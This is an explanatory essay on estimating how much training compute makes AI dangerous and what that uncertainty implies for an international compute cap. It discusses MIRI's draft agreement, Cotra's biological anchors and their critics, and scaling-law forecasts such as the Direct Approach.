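# Estimating how much training compute makes AI dangerous, and what the uncertainty means for a compute cap

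## What is being estimated, and why a compute cap needs it

A training-compute cap would forbid anyone to train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Proposals usually make the cap part of an international agreement, because a limit in one country would not bind developers elsewhere. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, published a draft of such an agreement. The United States and China would join first. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts the cap at 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI is thought to have used to train GPT-4, its 2023 model.

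The right number for a compute cap depends on how much computation it takes to train a dangerous system, and nobody knows how much that is. Some analysts try to infer it from the computation done by the human brain or by biological evolution. Others use the regular improvement of language models with scale, the trend in test results, or expert judgement. Still others think no estimate should be trusted. The estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, so the more careful ones give a probability distribution instead of a single figure.

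### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while a model learns from data. A large language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In training, software feeds the model text in small pieces (tokens, roughly fragments of words), compares its prediction of the next piece with the real one, and adjusts the parameters so that the next prediction comes out slightly better. The total amount of arithmetic depends, to a fair approximation, on the size of the model and the quantity of data, as Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, explains in a New York Times piece translated into Italian. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and working out the adjustments costs about twice as much again.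 That makes six operations for each parameter and each token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, which took about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 operations.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions. A training run's total FLOP is the number of chips multiplied by their working speed, measured in FLOP per second, and by the length of the run. MIRI calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. A thousand times as many chips, working together equally well, would take under 18 hours. A limit on FLOP would treat these two runs the same, whereas a limit on the number of chips would treat them very differently.

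Training compute usually means the computation used in a model's final training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, uses this definition, which leaves out the experiments that came before. Including those experiments can change which of two models ranks higher. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably used more computation to develop GPT-5 once the experiments are included. The definition also excludes inference compute, the computation used to run the finished model.

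These totals span too wide a range to read on a linear axis. Bhatia's figures put GPT-1 at about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP in 2018 and GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 in 2026, more than fifty million times as much. On a linear chart tall enough for Astra, GPT-4 would reach 2% of the height and GPT-3 would be invisible. Analysts therefore plot the exponent, log10 FLOP. Poleg does this in *Frontier training compute* for the largest run to date in each month since 2010. Each step up the axis is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude (OOM), and a straight line means exponential growth. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOM a year.

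### Why a cap counts compute and not capability

A cap limits compute to prevent dangerous capabilities, because a rule about the capabilities themselves might take effect too late. A developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and MIRI argues that a sufficiently dangerous system might by then be impossible to contain. The FLOP of a planned run can be calculated in advance from the number of chips and the schedule, and an inspector can stop a run that is about to exceed the cap. Hardware is also easier to monitor than software. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML produces, so MIRI's draft relies on tracking chips through these few companies and into monitored buildings.

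Compute is convenient to use, but it is only a proxy for dangerous capability, since performing 10^24 operations harms nobody in itself. A cap in FLOP protects people only if the people who set it have some idea of how much training compute puts the capability they fear within reach.

### Onset compute and its two conditions

Onset compute is the least training compute needed to reach a specified dangerous capability with the algorithms available on a specified date. It has no definite value unless both the capability and the date are given. Two analysts who estimate it at 10^25 and 10^29 FLOP may not disagree, if one is thinking of biological weapons and the other of superintelligence.

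To give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, a model needs deep knowledge of a few fields and some skill in troubleshooting, but it doesn't need to be better than people at most things. MIRI notes that AI companies have begun to say they cannot rule out that their own models could give such help with biological or chemical weapons. If the companies' worry is justified, the onset of this capability is at or below the training compute of existing models, and a cap at the present frontier would come too late to prevent it.

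Automating AI research is a different capability, and the question is how much compute it takes to train a system that can do the work of a leading laboratory's researchers on its own. OpenAI has announced the aim of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Such a system would matter to a cap even if it never hurt anyone directly, because it could find algorithms that reduce the compute needed for later training. MIRI adds that if many people had one, inspectors would find it harder to verify any limit on research.

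MIRI's draft is intended to prevent superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at practically all intellectual work. MIRI judged that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous "in the relevant sense", and the same text reports the companies' doubts about weapons. These statements are consistent because they concern two kinds of danger that begin at different points.

Most published estimates are for "transformative AI" rather than any of the three. The term usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A model could help someone make a pathogen without changing the economy, and cheap AI office workers might transform the economy without being able to outwit their employers. An estimate for transformative AI is therefore evidence about the compute at which a dangerous capability appears, but it has to be adjusted first. It should presumably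 be lowered for weapons, because the task is so much narrower, and probably raised for superintelligence, though nobody knows by how much.

The second condition is the date, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation by improving model design, training methods and data. MIRI describes its cap as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence "with pre-agreement algorithms and pre-agreement data quality". MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years later, so the relevant algorithms are those that exist when it begins, plus any found afterwards if the ban fails to stop all research.

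### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date, so it puts bigger training runs and better algorithms on one scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an example in its account of a forecasting survey. Suppose a later model used twice the compute of an earlier one, and its algorithms needed half as much compute to reach a given performance. Effective compute has then grown fourfold, so matching the later model with the old algorithms would have taken about four times the earlier model's compute.

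Suppose a capability needs 10^28 FLOP with 2026 algorithms, and algorithms later become ten times as efficient. The onset then drops to 10^27 FLOP. Equivalently, a run of 10^27 FLOP now amounts to 10^28 effective FLOP, measured in 2026 terms. A fixed cap in plain FLOP therefore allows more effective compute as algorithms improve.

Measuring the efficiency gain is harder than defining it, because someone has to decide when two models built in different ways perform equally well. METR notes that earlier work mostly compared how accurately models predict text, which misses improvements from post-training (the reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and added tools that follow the main training run). METR's survey instead used a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. Effective compute is useful, but estimating it requires more judgement than counting operations.

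### Reading the distribution

An uncertain onset is best shown as a cumulative distribution. The horizontal axis is training compute in log10 FLOP, and the height of the curve at each value x is the probability that the onset is x or less. The curve starts near 0% on the left, where hardly anyone thinks danger could begin, and climbs in an S shape towards 100%.

If the onset lies below the cap, somebody can reach the dangerous capability without breaking the rule. If it lies above, nobody can, as long as algorithms stay as they were on the stated date. The height of the curve at the cap is therefore the probability that a permitted run can be dangerous. A particular run at the onset may still not be dangerous, because a developer with poor data or a clumsy design may use that much compute without reaching the capability. The onset is one fixed but unknown quantity, so the probability does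 not apply separately to each run the way the chance of a crash applies to each flight. If the onset lies below the cap, any developer who knows how can train the dangerous system within the rule.

An invented example makes this concrete. Let the onset follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) in log10 FLOP, with its median at 10^29 and a standard deviation of 2 OOM. These numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are nobody's estimate. Half the probability lies below 10^29 FLOP and half above. The middle 90% runs from 29 − 1.645 × 2 to 29 + 1.645 × 2 on the log scale, or from about 10^25.7 to 10^32.3, and the top of that range is nearly four million times the bottom. For a cap at 10^c FLOP,

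P(onset ≤ cap) = Φ((c − 29) / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative function of the standard normal distribution, found in any statistics table. A cap at 10^25 sits two standard deviations below the median, and Φ(−2) is 2.3%. At 10^27 the result is 15.9%.

The curve can also be read the other way, from a probability to a cap. Someone who will accept a 1% chance that permitted runs can be dangerous would set the cap at the 1% quantile, the compute level with 1% of the probability below it. Here that is about 10^24.35, or 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Accepting 5% instead raises the cap to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The median affects this choice only by shifting the position of the lower tail.

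Better algorithms shift the whole curve to the left. A tenfold gain in efficiency moves the example's median to 10^28. The probability that the dangerous level of compute lies below a fixed cap of 10^24 then rises from 0.6% to 2.3%.

### Where existing models and legal lines fall

The table places some known quantities on this scale. The last column gives the height of the invented curve at each point. This is only for practice in reading the curve and is not based on what the listed models turned out to be able to do.

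| Reference point | Training FLOP | log10 | Illustrative probability that the onset is no higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins in MIRI's draft | 10^22 | 22.0 | 0.02% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.15 × 10^23 | 23.5 | 0.3% |
| Cap in MIRI's draft | 10^24 | 24.0 | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | about 4 × 10^24 | 24.6 | 1.4% |
| Line in the EU's AI Act | 10^25 | 25.0 | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2.1 × 10^25 | 25.3 | 3.3% |
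| Line in California's SB 53 | 10^26 | 26.0 | 6.7% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | 26.7 | 12.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10^27 | just under 27.0 | just under 16% |

Most compute figures for recent models are estimates by outsiders, because the big developers do not publish the details. Where it can, Epoch AI estimates compute from model size and data, or from hardware and training time. Otherwise, it infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, or a third of an OOM. An error of that size is serious for a company accused of exceeding a legal limit, but small compared with a distribution more than six OOM wide.

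The top of the scale is the least settled. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI called Astra's training its largest run and said it used more than 100,000 chips. If each chip managed 10^15 useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would perform 10^27 operations in 10^7 seconds, or just under four months, so Bhatia's figure of nearly 10^27 is at least plausible. Epoch AI's overview lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest known run, at about half Bhatia's figure. Newer or unreleased models may have taken more. If growth continues at fivefold a year, the largest run would pass 10^29 FLOP, the median of the invented distribution, about three years after Astra.

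The two legal thresholds place duties on developers who cross them but don't prohibit training, so they are not caps. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning, to define a "frontier model". By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above the European threshold.

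MIRI's draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. That cap is almost a thousand times below Astra's training compute and slightly below that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download. MIRI estimates that a run at the cap costs around a million dollars. Training GPT-3 would still be legal under supervision, since the draft requires monitoring from 10^22 FLOP upwards. Post-training has a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP. MIRI deliberately set the cap far below the frontier as a precaution, because nobody knows how much training compute makes AI dangerous.

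## Estimating from the brain and from evolution

The human brain is the one known system with general intelligence, so the computation that went into making it is a natural guide to how much a machine might need. The most thorough attempt at such an estimate is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. TAI stands for transformative AI. Cotra estimated the minimum compute needed to train a single transformative model with 2020 algorithms, which is the onset compute for that capability at that date.

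It's unclear what should count as the brain's training. A child learns for a few decades, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce a brain that could learn so fast. Cotra inferred a compute requirement from each of six biological starting points, or anchors, and combined the results, weighting each by how plausible she found it.

### The formula

Four of the six anchors use the same formula:

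training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. The model must learn from K × P^α data points. Cotra's central values are about 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, which she based on how the data needs of existing networks grow with their size.

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. Epoch AI explains that for a language model, this is the time it takes to process three or four words. A model that performs a thousand times as many operations per second as the brain, and also reads a thousand times as fast as a person, therefore performs as many operations in a subjective second as the brain does in one second.

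F starts from an estimate of the brain's speed. Joe Carlsmith studied the question for Open Philanthropy, consulting more than 30 experts and comparing four methods. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%. Cotra used 10^15 for the brain and multiplied it by ten because she expected human designs to be less efficient than biological ones, which makes F about 10^16. Based on existing networks, she assumed roughly 30 operations per parameter per subjective second. This gives P ≈ 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

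The horizon length H is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It may be only a word or so for predicting text, but it might be months for learning a new profession. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

Her case for long horizons begins with how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet GPT-3 was much less useful than a person in almost any job. A transformative model would probably have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do. Natural selection developed that ability over generations lasting months or years, so comparing two candidate models might take as long. But people can shorten the horizon by rewarding a good step before its results are in, or by breaking a long task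 into short ones. Some skills learned on short tasks also carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota became very strong with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about twenty.

Cotra split the range into short, medium and long horizons. The medium one runs from 1,000 to a million seconds, with a midpoint of 3.2 × 10^4 seconds, or nearly nine hours. With that midpoint the calculation goes as follows:

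- data points: 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14
- computation per data point: 10^16 × 3.2 × 10^4 = 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP
- total: about 2 × 10^35 FLOP

Cotra's published median for this anchor is 3 × 10^34, about a seventh of that. She combined whole distributions for the inputs, so the median of the result can differ from the product of the central values.

An error in F changes the compute estimate more than an equal error in H. If the horizon H is ten times longer, training takes ten times the compute. If F is ten times larger, the model also has ten times as many parameters, which need 10^0.8 times as much data, so compute rises by a factor of 10^1.8, or about 63.

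### Six anchors and their weights

The lifetime anchor does not use the formula. It starts with a brain performing 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, which totals 10^24 operations. Cotra multiplied this by roughly a thousand, partly because networks need far more examples than children do and partly because manufactured things usually cost much more to make than their natural counterparts. She then gave less weight to compute levels that companies could already afford, which raised the median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

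The evolution anchor is an estimate of the total computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons, over about 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was no more complex than a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10^21 such creatures were alive at any one time. She estimated that a nematode performs 10^4 FLOP per second. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^41 FLOP.

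| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Network somewhat larger than the brain, 1 to 1,000 seconds per data point | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 1 to 32 years per data point | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Same network as for the short horizon, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
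| Long horizon | Same network, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than all of these | None | No estimate | 10% |

The weights are judgements, but Cotra gave reasons for them. She doubted the genome anchor because of what it implied about the cost of training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. For an ordinary network between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, with a horizon of one hour, her formula gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would have cost about $200 million at 2020 prices, so it was unsurprising that nobody had spent it on a game. If the model needed only as many parameters as a mouse's genome has bytes, training would have cost a few million dollars. Several laboratories could have paid that, but none had produced such a model.

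Cotra also thought the requirement was unlikely to exceed the evolution anchor. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. By her count, all the nervous systems on Earth perform more than that in a second, so if training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish.

The evolution figure is the least certain in the table. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects criticisms of it and the estimates that would follow from them. Ahuja and Schmidt's own replacement is 2 × 10^40 FLOP, which they calculated from the solar energy that reaches the Earth and the rate at which a human body turns energy into computation. Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take about 10^60 FLOP. This range of twenty orders of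 magnitude matters less for a cap than for a forecast of dates, because nearly all of the dispute concerns compute far above anything a cap would allow.

The complete mixture is about as wide, at some 20 OOM. Cotra gave practically no probability to anything below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP, and half of the evolution anchor's probability lies above 10^41 FLOP, which is 18 OOM higher. The upper half of that anchor accounts for the rest of the range. Horizon length alone contributes nine OOM. Better neuroscience could narrow the estimate of F, but the anchors differ mainly over how much of evolution's work researchers can skip, and neuroscience wouldn't settle that.

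### How the forecast fared

To estimate a date, Cotra compared the requirement with the compute a project could afford each year, given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. The blogger Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the resulting odds of transformative AI: 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Alexander revisited the forecast in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and found that most of its inputs had held up. Spending on AI and the price of computation had moved roughly as Cotra expected, but algorithms had improved faster. She had assumed they would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI later estimated about 3 times. Over six years, that compounds to a factor of 729 instead of less than 5. Alexander estimates that effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 Cotra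 expected.

The error goes back to one study of image recognition, in which Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute successive models needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012. The amount halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving, every two to three years, because researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative task that no model yet performs. Alexander thinks matching AlexNet was the wrong measure, because it was an easy task with little room left to improve, while methods at the frontier still had much more room. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

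None of this directly tests the compute requirement, which is what matters for a cap. A forecast can get the requirement right and the date wrong, or the reverse. GPT-6 Astra's training run used nearly 10^27 FLOP, which comes to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms after multiplying by 729 for better algorithms. That is above the median of the lifetime anchor and about one order of magnitude below the median of the short-horizon anchor. Most of Cotra's distribution lies higher still, at levels nobody is known to have tried.

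### The objection to the whole method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks the approach fails whatever anchor is chosen. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody would conclude that human-level AI arrives once computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that chips and neurons use energy in quite different ways. They presumably use computation in different ways too, and Yudkowsky thinks comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how each uses it. The analogy is a little unfair, since computation is surely closer to thinking than electricity is, but it shows that forecasters need to explain why the brain's computation should be close to the amount AI needs.

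Yudkowsky's historical argument is harder to answer. If algorithms improve by a steady factor, old algorithms should match new ones given enough extra compute. At Cotra's rate, the techniques of 2006 could have produced a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players. But in 2006 researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep, and extra compute would not have helped. The compute required under a given year's algorithms may be unattainable, then fall suddenly when someone finds a method that can make use of more compute. A cap that allows for a fixed yearly improvement would not account for such a drop.

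Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the specific criticisms but still finds the method useful. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he treats the result as a rough upper limit. If an extremely wasteful training run would work, then by the time someone can afford it, developers will have either that route or a cheaper one. In his dialogue, Yudkowsky objects that such a limit holds only if the wasteful run would work at all. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stall at around the level of GPT-4. Later models also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so they don't quite test what he had in mind, but they have gone far beyond GPT-4.

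Even if Karnofsky is right, an upper bound on the compute at which AI becomes dangerous is of limited use for setting a cap. It shows that a cap above the bound would probably fail, but not how far below it danger might begin.

Alexander's retrospective partly defends the method. He grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than 2050, but argues that deep learning has mostly continued to scale and that no new paradigm had overturned the calculation by early 2026. He also argues that the strange anchors did little harm, because the highest and lowest cancel out. Keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast.

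Critics answer that averaging helps only when the estimates are sound. It reduces noise if several methods measure the same thing, and it is a fair way to handle doubt about which of several good hypotheses is true. But a procedure that counts the neural activity of worms as part of the compute needed to produce human intelligence may not produce good hypotheses. In that case, there is reason to doubt the middle estimates too, even if they look sensible. Critics also dispute the claim that nothing fundamental has changed, because models that reason at length before answering have improved greatly without the hundredfold increases in training compute that separated earlier GPT generations.

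The cancelling doesn't help in choosing a cap, because it happens in the middle of the distribution. Half of the lifetime anchor's probability lies below 10^28 FLOP, so with a weight of 5% it puts 2.5% of the total probability there. Tripling its weight would raise that to 7.5%, which matters for a cap even though the median would barely move and a forecaster of dates could ignore the change.

Alexander also rules out the anchor with a horizon of seconds too quickly, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks a finished model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon describes the experience that goes into each data point during training. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now complete tasks that take people hours, which suggests that short-horizon training generalises well. If anything, that supports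 the short-horizon anchor and its lower compute requirement.

### From transformative AI to danger

To turn Cotra's distribution into one for dangerous capabilities, an analyst must first change the target. She defined a transformative model by its effect on the economy, roughly a tenfold increase in the rate of growth. One of her two routes to this is an automated scientist that can do the hardest parts of research. That is close to automating AI research, so that target needs little adjustment. Helping with biological weapons is a much narrower capability. Cotra thought short-horizon models could take over more than 5% of economically valuable work or make it much more efficient, and troubleshooting a laboratory protocol might well be work of that kind.

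Suppose, for illustration, that such help needs short-horizon training and a model with a hundredth of Cotra's F. Each tenfold reduction in F lowers the compute requirement by 1.8 OOM, so the requirement falls by 3.6 OOM, from 10^31 to about 10^27.4 FLOP. Nobody has shown that a hundredth is the right fraction.

The medians also need adjusting for six years of algorithmic progress. At 3 times a year, that progress amounts to 2.9 OOM, which lowers the lifetime median to about 10^25 FLOP, the short-horizon median to 10^28 and the medium-horizon median to 4 × 10^31. The rate is disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites several estimates of three to four times a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 times for recent models catching up with earlier ones. Moving every anchor by the same amount is also crude. Cotra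 set a different maximum for algorithmic improvement under each anchor, since a better way to train language models need not reduce the compute needed to rerun evolution.

With the new date, the estimate in the hypothetical weapons example drops to about 10^24.5 FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-R1's training compute. For a capability that might appear with so little compute, testing existing models is more informative than estimating from the brain.

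Finally, the estimate has to describe the smallest run that would be enough, because the cap has to hold against the best team. A developer under a cap would have good reason to use as little compute as possible. Cotra aimed for a minimum, but she built most of her anchors from typical assumptions: an ordinary ratio of computation to parameters, ordinary data needs, and a tenfold handicap for human design. If the best team could avoid just the handicap, F would fall to 10^15 and the training requirement would fall by another 1.8 OOM.

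Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, the successor to Cotra's, replaces the single threshold with a transition from AI that can do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of it. Davidson expected this transition to take about three years. In the model, each gain in automation speeds up the research that produces the next. Alexander reports that adding this feedback brought the median date forward by ten years, to 2043, and that the date moved to 2030 when John Crox reran the model in 2025 with Epoch AI's figures.

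The feedback matters for a cap because even a system well short of full automation could reduce the training compute at which later systems become dangerous. But Davidson still has to estimate how much compute full automation requires, so the uncertainty in Cotra's anchors also affects his results.

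## Estimating from the scaling laws of language models

Language models predict text better as training compute grows, and the improvement follows a smooth curve that researchers can measure without knowing anything about brains. Cotra considered extending this curve until it reached transformative AI, but dropped the idea because it was unclear which measure of performance to use. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed measuring how much of a model's writing an expert has to read before recognising that a machine wrote it. Its method, the Direct Approach, converts a target for that amount into the training compute needed to reach it.

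### From training compute to convincing text

The curve describes a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average over many tokens is the model's loss in nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

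L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. Barnett and Besiroglu interpret it as the entropy of human text, the unpredictability that no model can remove because a writer could always have continued differently.

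On that reading, the excess loss, L − E, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human text and the model. This is the average evidence per token that an ideal judge gets, where an ideal judge knows exactly how probable every text is under both sources. The judge starts at even odds, updates them after each token, and stops at 90% confidence, which means odds of 9 to 1, or ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats of evidence. The judge will stop at the wrong answer one time in ten, so the average net evidence at stopping is (0.9 − 0.1) × 2.2 ≈ 1.76 nats. Dividing this by the excess loss gives the average number of tokens the judge needs.

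Human judges need more text. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person extracts only a fixed fraction of the evidence in each token, and they call the inverse of that fraction the slowdown factor, s. The number of tokens a person needs is then

k = 1.76 × s / (L − E)

The same reasoning applies to other tasks, with moves or actions in place of tokens. If a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program from another grandmaster, and nearly all games end sooner, the program presumably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

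### A worked example

Barnett and Besiroglu chose writing scientific papers as their transformative task, since a system that automated science would probably transform the economy. In a forecasting model built on their method, Epoch AI gave k an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a median of about 21,000, or nearly four papers of average length. The median slowdown is 53. Both estimates came from polls of Epoch AI's staff.

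With those medians, the calculation runs as follows:

- excess loss: 1.76 × 53 / 21,000 ≈ 0.0044 nats per token
- cheapest model and dataset that reach it: N ≈ 4 × 10^15 parameters and D ≈ 4.6 × 10^18 tokens
- training compute: 6 × N × D ≈ 10^35 FLOP

The combination of model size N and data D that takes the least compute makes αA/N^α equal to βB/D^β, so that neither a slightly larger model nor slightly more data would be a better use of the compute.

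DeepMind's Chinchilla, which Hoffmann's team trained to test their results, is still far from this target. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The formula gives it an excess loss of about 0.25 nats, so an ideal judge would need about seven tokens to recognise its writing. A person with a slowdown of 53 would need about 380, and the target is 55 times as many.

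That factor of 55 adds greatly to the compute requirement because k grows slowly with compute. When compute is split optimally between parameters and data, the excess loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power αβ/(α + β), which is about 0.15. Ten times the compute therefore raises k by only 42%, and a tenfold increase in k requires 6.5 OOM more compute. The slowdown s matters just as much because the calculation uses only the ratio k/s. If judges are twice as perceptive as Epoch AI's staff assumed, the compute requirement rises by 2 OOM.

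Epoch AI's 80% range for k alone therefore covers 13 orders of magnitude (OOM) of compute. Adding its uncertainty about the slowdown widens the range to almost 18 OOM, even with the scaling law held fixed. Barnett had criticised Cotra's distribution as uninformative because it spanned more than 20 OOM. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the forecasters who supplied inputs to the model gave far lower probabilities themselves than the model produced.

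### How far the constants can be trusted

Epoch AI's description of its model gives A as 306 instead of Hoffmann's 406.4. This looks like a misprint and matters little, since it lowers the answer only by a factor of 2.3. A year later, *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reported a more serious problem with the constants. They reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann's training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart, fitted the formula again, and got a much better fit with different constants. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fit was off because their software had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made the search for the best fit stop too early.

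| Constants | Compute for k = 21,000 and s = 53 | Cost of a tenfold increase in k |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, as published | 10^35.1 FLOP | 6.5 OOM |
| Hoffmann, with A = 306 | 10^34.7 FLOP | 6.5 OOM |
| Hoffmann, before rounding | 10^34.8 FLOP | 6.5 OOM |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 10^32.4 FLOP | 5.6 OOM |

The corrected fit lowers the requirement by a factor of about 400. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reports a similar change from rerunning a version of Epoch AI's code with somewhat different assumptions, which lowered the median from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP. Even the new constants depend on a few data points, since the replication left out five runs with unusually high losses, and putting them back lowers the worked example to about 10^31 FLOP.

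A better fitting procedure would not remove the problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for curves that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as the curve the standard procedure returns. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, these curves' estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arose because the standard procedure failed to find the best fit. But on synthetic data, the estimates from two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. A factor of 300 is an extrapolation of 2.5 OOM, whereas the worked example extrapolates more than 11 OOM beyond Chinchilla.

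*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the formula some support, finding that Chinchilla's guidance holds up when the analysis changes. But that guidance is about how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data, and a formula that gets the division right can still be badly wrong about the loss at a hundred billion times the compute. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, concludes that differences in the formula, the training set-up and the fitting can significantly change the results.

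The worked example also needs an implausible amount of text, about 15 million times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Developers would have to repeat their data or generate more, but *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) points out that researchers calibrated the formula on plentiful data that models saw only once. The formula has no term for overfitting, in which a model memorises repeated examples and gets worse at predicting new ones.

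Finally, Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03 nats, about seven times the target excess loss in the example. If the true entropy of text is 0.03 nats below the fitted value, text from a model that seemed to have reached the target could be distinguished from human writing after about 2,700 tokens instead of 21,000. E may also not be the entropy of text. One reader of Barnett's plain-language account, *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, objected that E is only the limit for one kind of model trained in one way. Barnett replied that E should equal the entropy of text for a sufficiently flexible kind of model, but conceded that real models probably fall short, partly because they can take in only a limited stretch of text at once.

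### Why the result is an upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu present their estimate as an upper bound, because a model can be competent without resembling a person. A program can play Go extremely well and still be easy to tell from a human player.

Reinforcement learning strengthens this objection. Developers can reward a model for code that runs or a proof that checks, whether or not a person would have written it that way. This training usually starts from a model that has already learned to predict human text, so developers still spend a good deal of compute on imitation. But they can start reinforcement learning long before the imitation is nearly perfect, and so skip the last stretch of imitation training, which accounts for almost all the compute in the formula.

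Current models suggest that the gap is large. Suppose all of GPT-6 Astra's nearly 10^27 FLOP had gone into predicting text, and that algorithms had become three times as efficient each year since 2022. With the original constants and the median slowdown, a judge would need about 2,400 tokens, less than four pages, to recognise its writing. Yet models can already complete software tasks that take people hours. Either the slowdown is much larger than 53, or models become competent well before their writing becomes indistinguishable in this sense.

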